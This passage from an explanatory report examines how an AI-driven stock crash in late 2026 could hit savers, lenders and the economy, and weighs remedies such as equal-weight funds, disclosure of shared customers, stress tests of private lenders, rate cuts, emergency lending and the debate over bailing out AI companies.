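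Low spreads show that lenders are not afraid, but lenders may be wrong. In June 2007, before the last financial crisis, the spread on junk bonds was also near its lowest ever, at about 2.4 percentage points. Lehman Brothers failed 15 months later.

The lack of serious trouble in November is only weak evidence that the financial system could survive an AI crash. Suppose a reader thought in October that there was a 30% chance the system was too fragile to survive one. A fragile system might still get through a 12% fall in share prices without serious trouble 80% of the time, and a sturdy one 98% of the time. On these rough figures, the reader should lower the 30% only to about 26%.

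If shares had instead fallen 40% and stayed there, a fragile system might have escaped serious trouble only 20% of the time, and a sturdy one 90%. Calm after that fall would have lowered the probability that the system was fragile from 30% to about 9%. These percentages are invented, but with any similar set, calm is good evidence that a system is sturdy only after a shock that would probably have broken a fragile one.

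During the November fall, lenders charged CoreWeave far more than Microsoft and hardly raised borrowing costs for sound companies outside AI. Lenders who can still tell borrowers apart are less likely to stop lending to everyone. It is much less certain that they could still do so after several large defaults, especially in private credit, where lenders know less about one another's loans.

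## What could limit the damage

Savers, lenders and the wider economy need different protection, and most of it costs something even if no crash comes. An equal-weight fund can reduce a saver's loss when Nvidia's shares fall, but it cannot help a data-centre developer that needs a new loan. A cut in interest rates might help the developer, but a pension fund would still not know how much of its money depends on Meta.

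### Index funds that hold less of the largest companies

An equal-weight fund puts the same amount into every company in an index. In the S&P 500 that is about 0.2% each, so the ten largest make up 2% of the fund instead of 39%. Technology's weight falls from 34% to about 15%, according to Thackray's *Equal weight S&P 500 ETFs playing defence* (2026). A capped fund is a milder version that weights companies by market value but limits each one to a maximum weight and spreads the excess over the others.

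Suppose the ten largest companies make up 30% of an ordinary index of 500 companies. They then rise 80% while the other 490 rise 20%, which takes the top ten to 39% of the index. Just before a crash, the capped fund, which limits each company to 2%, and the equal-weight fund both return to their target weights. In the crash, the top ten lose half their value and the others fall 20%.

| $10,000 invested | Ordinary index | 2% cap | Equal weight |
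|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at the start | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| Value after the rise | $13,800 | $13,200 | $12,120 |
| Value after the crash | $9,420 | $9,768 | $9,623 |
| Value if the same rise happens again instead | $19,800 | $17,424 | $14,689 |

With the cap, the saver gains $600 less during the rise but ends up $348 ahead after the crash. If the boom continues, the capped saver ends up $2,376 behind. If the other stocks fall 20%, the ten largest would have to fall more than about 37% for the cap to leave the saver better off. The equal-weight fund falls least in the crash but still ends below the capped fund because it gained less during the rise.

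The equal-weight S&P 500 rose 4.8% in October 2026 and beat the ordinary index by 5.7 percentage points, its widest monthly lead since April 2009, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026). The ordinary index therefore lost about 0.9%. But Thackray notes that the ordinary index has been a good choice since the 2008 crisis, because large companies have done better than small ones.

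Financial advisers had turned to equal weighting before the sell-off because they were worried about concentration. Greenberg (2026) reports in *Equal-weight S&P 500 fund breaks $100 billion mark as advisors diversify* that the largest such fund, run by Invesco, passed $100 billion in August for the first time since its launch in 2003. Estrada (2026) reports in *Why ‘equal weight’ S&P 500 funds are having a moment* that the fund was up almost 16% for the year by late August, so some buyers may have been chasing that gain rather than seeking protection.

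Equal weighting cannot work for everyone. An equal-weight fund with $100 billion holds about $200 million of each company. If savers moved $10 trillion into such funds, the funds would need $20 billion of each company, about the entire market value of some of the smallest in the index. The buying would push up those companies' share prices sharply, and savers would then own overpriced small companies instead of overpriced large ones.

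### Bonds, foreign shares and default funds

In a general crash, moving money into bonds gives more protection than moving it into an equal-weight fund, which still holds only shares. In the crash described above, $100,000 in an ordinary S&P 500 fund would lose about $31,700. The same money in government bonds would probably keep most of its value unless interest rates rose sharply.

That safety was expensive in 2026. A saver who moved $100,000 from the S&P 500 into bonds in late March had missed a gain of about $23,000 by 6 October. On 4 December, after the sell-off, the missed gain was still almost $15,000, and bonds paying 5% a year would have earned back only about $3,400 of it. Savers who buy foreign shares instead give up less of the growth they hope for, but they get less protection, since shares in countries such as South Korea fell with American ones.

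Most savers never choose between these options, so a change to the default fund would affect far more people than advice would. An employer could pick a target-date fund that caps its largest holdings or owns fewer US shares. But employers have little reason to be the first to do so. If such a fund trails the market for ten years, workers may complain or sue, and few will thank the employer for protecting them against a crash that didn't happen.

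The Trump administration has made it easier for 401(k) plans to invest in private funds. Supporters argue that workplace plans have shut most Americans out of certain investments for years (Miller, 2026, *Giving Americans More Choices for Their Retirement Savings*). Holding more kinds of investment can reduce a saver's dependence on the stock market.

Private funds may not reduce savers' dependence on AI. Palladino cites an estimate by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform that private equity firms account for 25% to 30% of data-centre financing. A saver who sold Microsoft shares and bought into a private fund could end up owning part of a data centre that Microsoft rents. The stake in the fund would also be harder to sell than the shares, and Palladino objects that these funds do not have to disclose such risks to savers.

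### Disclosure of shared customers

Stefan Hepp wants investors in private funds to demand the names of the companies whose payments ultimately support their investments. Hepp also suggests asking how easily those customers can cancel and where else the investor depends on the same payments.

Suppose a pension fund with $10 billion owns $250 million of Meta shares. It also has $400 million in an infrastructure fund that gets half its income from rent paid by Meta, and $500 million in private credit funds that have lent a quarter of their money to Meta's data-centre projects. Its reports show 2.5% of its assets in Meta. Full disclosure would let it add the $325 million of indirect exposure, see that 5.75% of its assets depend on the company, and limit the total.

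Disclosure would cost little compared with the sums at stake, but developers and tenants often treat their contracts as trade secrets. It could also cause the trouble it is meant to prevent if investors learned during a slump that a fund depended on one weak customer and all asked for their money back, so it is safer to begin while lenders are calm.

Companies could also disclose more of their off-balance-sheet commitments in their accounts, but new accounting rules can have side effects. In an article summarised by ProMarket, the researcher Hera Hyeonseo Lee argues that a 2016 US rule meant to fix a flaw that contributed to the 2008 crisis now encourages technology companies to invest in AI start-ups, because a rise in a start-up's valuation also raises the investing company's valuation.

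### Stress tests that cover private lenders

An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank could survive a bad scenario, while a system-wide test also examines what banks, funds and insurers would do at the same time. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling $2 billion of bonds in a week when the market can absorb only $5 billion. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together the funds would sell $20 billion of bonds and push prices down for everyone.

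The Bank of England is running a system-wide stress test of private markets, only the second system-wide test in Britain, and expects to finish it in 2027. The scenario is a deep global recession that also lowers the value of AI companies and holds back AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank has discussed making AI the subject of the next test but has not decided.

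The test could reveal links between lenders that no single lender can see. But its results will come too late to help if a crash comes in the next few months, and it covers only the British part of the boom, which is mostly American. Hepp proposes that pension funds and insurers run their own tests in the meantime, covering loans and leases that depend on AI as well as AI shares.

### Bank capital

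British regulators require banks to hold an extra buffer of capital and can release it in a downturn. For a bank with £100 billion of loans and other assets in Britain, adjusted for risk, a 2% buffer is £2 billion. If regulators release it, the bank can lose £2 billion without having to cut its lending to stay within the rules.

In early November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept this buffer at 2%, although it thought linked shocks had become more likely, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). On 26 November it kept its 13% benchmark for major banks' capital, announced plans to lower some minimum requirements, and warned that trouble in energy, government debt and AI financing could occur at the same time, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

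Lowering bank capital requirements during a risky boom looks inconsistent. The Bank of England says that British banks have been resilient and that the changes will support growth. The decision also matters less for AI than it would have for mortgages in 2007, because private funds are likely to take the first losses on AI debt, and bank capital rules do not apply to them. Much stricter rules for banks could push more AI lending into private credit, where regulators know less about it. Still, banks that lend to these funds would need their capital if the funds' own money ran out, and the best time to build it is before a crash.

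### How far the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates

Lower interest rates help borrowers who need new loans and encourage other companies and households to spend. On a $10 billion floating-rate loan, a cut of two percentage points saves the borrower $200 million a year. Some of the help from lower rates would go to weak AI companies, but most would go to homebuyers and businesses outside the industry.

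In late October the Federal Reserve voted 10 to 2 to keep its main rate between 3.75% and 4% (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). It could therefore cut by almost four points before reaching zero, slightly less than the 4.75 points it cut in 2001 and the roughly five points it cut in the last financial crisis.

Inflation limits the Fed's ability to respond by cutting interest rates. The Fed was expected to raise rates in December and was likely to signal at least one more increase in 2027, according to ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026).

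In *The Fed's decision to hold interest rates steady*, Pringle (2026) attributes the Fed's inflation problem mainly to the Middle East, where war has disrupted energy supplies. Expensive oil raises prices and leaves households with less to spend on other things. Cutting rates would support spending but could prolong inflation.

Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, fell from about $103 a barrel on 3 November to $91 on 26 November, according to Financial News. A further fall would give the Fed more freedom, but perhaps not enough, because policymakers saw inflation spreading to more parts of the economy (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening*).

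A large crash would reduce inflation, because people who have lost money buy less. The Fed would then probably cut rates despite its plans in December. But if it waited six months for proof that inflation was falling, some borrowers would need new loans before the cuts came. The Fed also controls short-term rates more directly than the long-term rates at which companies finance data centres. If investors thought it had given up on inflation, long-term rates could rise even as the Fed cut short-term ones.

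### Emergency loans and rescues

A central bank can lend to sound institutions that have temporarily run out of cash. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of good loans, funded by $90 billion of debt and $10 billion from shareholders. In a panic, its lenders refuse to renew $20 billion of that debt. If buyers will pay only 60 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell about $33 billion of loans to raise the cash. It loses about $13 billion, more than the shareholders' $10 billion, and becomes insolvent. If the Fed instead lends it $20 billion, with $25 billion of the loans as security, the bank can wait for its customers to repay and then pay the Fed back with interest.

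A government rescue moves a loss to taxpayers. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion on a data centre now worth $6 billion. The government could lend the developer the missing $4 billion so that its other lenders were repaid in full, but the developer would then have nothing left to repay the government.

Since 2010, US law has barred the Fed from creating an emergency programme to save one failing company or lend to insolvent borrowers. The Fed also needs the Treasury secretary's approval for any emergency programme. Solvency is hard to judge in a panic, because a bank may be solvent if its AI loans are worth 90 cents on the dollar and insolvent if they are worth 70. Lenders who expect emergency loans may also take more risks.

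Inflation limits the Fed's emergency lending much less than it limits rate cuts. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed opened an emergency lending programme for banks and raised interest rates ten days later.

### Public spending and debt

Governments can also support people who lose their jobs, whatever happens to AI companies. Unemployment benefits and temporary tax cuts help people keep spending at shops and restaurants.

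The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is making governments less able to respond to future shocks. Government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several rich countries. The US government owed about $40 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. If the average interest rate on that debt eventually rose by one percentage point, the government would pay about $400 billion more in interest each year.

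Even so, the US could probably afford to respond to a mild recession. In TS Lombard's scenario, GDP ends up about 2% lower than it would have been, a gap of roughly $660 billion. Borrowing that much at 5% would cost $33 billion a year in interest, or 0.1% of GDP. Investors also tend to buy government bonds when shares fall, as they did on 5 November, and that lowers the government's borrowing costs.

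That help could fail in a severe crisis. The Bank of England said hedge funds that lost money on shares might sell government bonds to raise cash. Governments would then face higher interest rates just as they needed to borrow.

### The debate over rescuing AI companies

Some campaigners think AI companies are already preparing to ask for public money. The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* claims that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a stake worth billions of dollars. It also cites a November 2025 call by OpenAI's finance chief for a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt. She soon withdrew the remark, and chief executive Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

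On 20 November, the worst day of the sell-off, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, urged Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry under any circumstances in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Two of its staff, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, had made the political case in August in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026). They draw on the Great Recession to argue that voters in a crisis must feel that officials are serving them, not enriching the rich. They think Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing a rescue.

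There is also an economic reason to decide early. If lenders expect a 10% chance of default each year and a 60% loss when it happens, they need about six percentage points of extra interest to break even. If they expect the government to cover half the loss, they need only three. On $1 billion of debt, the expectation of a rescue saves the borrower $30 million a year, which encourages it to build more.

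*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for bailouts. But a government that promises in advance not to rescue companies may break that promise in a panic. In 2008 the US government let Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

A data centre's buildings and chips remain when its owner goes bankrupt, which weakens the argument that a rescue is needed for the country's security and economic growth. Hepp points out that the fibre networks of the late 1990s became indispensable although many of their first owners failed. Roche similarly thinks AI might reach full adoption only after a financial crisis. A new owner who buys a $10 billion data centre for $4 billion can charge less for computing and still make a profit. A rescue would be easier to defend if a sudden shutdown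 threatened hospitals or banks. Even then, the government could pay to keep the service running without repaying shareholders.

Critics also disagree with the White House over what counts as a rescue. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as part of a plan to shield AI from economic reality. Calling faster permits a bailout is a stretch, because they help companies build but do not make taxpayers cover a bad loan. The word fits subsidies and loan guarantees much better.

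### Whether savers' dependence protects Big Tech from regulation

Americans' retirement savings depend heavily on about a dozen large technology companies. Lee, a doctoral researcher in sociology at Binghamton University, argues that this makes it politically difficult to regulate the companies in any way that might lower their value, including through many of these measures.

Her premise is sound, and Garfinkle shares it in *Your 401(k) is funding the AI boom* (2026). The sell-off also produced a clear example of the argument she expects politicians to face. On 5 November, Smith's *Democrats Haven't Taken Power Yet* (2026), published on the conservative site RedState, blamed the Democrats' AI agenda for losses in readers' portfolios. Later that month, Trump admitted that falling share prices had probably influenced his thinking about Huang's return to Nvidia.

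The elections of 3 November count against a strong version of her claim. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. She also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided most votes outside some local races. The poll result and Hashim's view can both be right, because someone may care a lot about data centres and still vote for the party they always support.

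But people voted two days before the Nasdaq's plunge. AI stocks had already fallen, yet few voters could have known how strongly the market would react to the result. Politicians' actions afterwards are a better test. The Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium on data centres the following week (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). On 17 November, during the S&P 500's losing streak, leading House Democrats did the same (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Two weeks later, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that voters had backed rules for AI and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026).

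These are calls for action, and Congress had not passed a moratorium. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) describes a dilemma for Democrats, who want to lower electricity bills without stalling the investment that helps drive the economy. That partly supports Lee, although Democrats fear slower growth as much as smaller retirement accounts.

The best objection to Lee is that a lack of government regulation also harms voters. Critics blame data centres for higher electricity bills, pollution and noise. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed making data centres supply their own power so that households do not bear the cost.

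Suppose regulation lowered the value of the ten largest companies by 5% but prevented a $20 increase in monthly power bills. The 30-year-old with $40,000 in her 401(k) has about $8,700 in those companies, so she would lose $437 on paper and save that much on electricity in less than two years. The 58-year-old with $1 million would lose about $8,200, which would take 34 years to recover in electricity savings. Roughly four in ten American households own no shares and would only gain. Lee's argument therefore best describes wealthy older savers, who are fewer in number but vote and donate more than most people.

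The obstacle also depends on the measure. A moratorium cuts chipmakers' expected sales at once and can leave a developer paying interest on a site it may not finish. Palladino welcomes the votes against data centres but warns that they do not remove the debt companies have already taken on. Making companies disclose their leases, or testing private lenders, would not stop construction. Share prices might still fall if the disclosures or test results were bad, but savers would be losing money on risks they already had.
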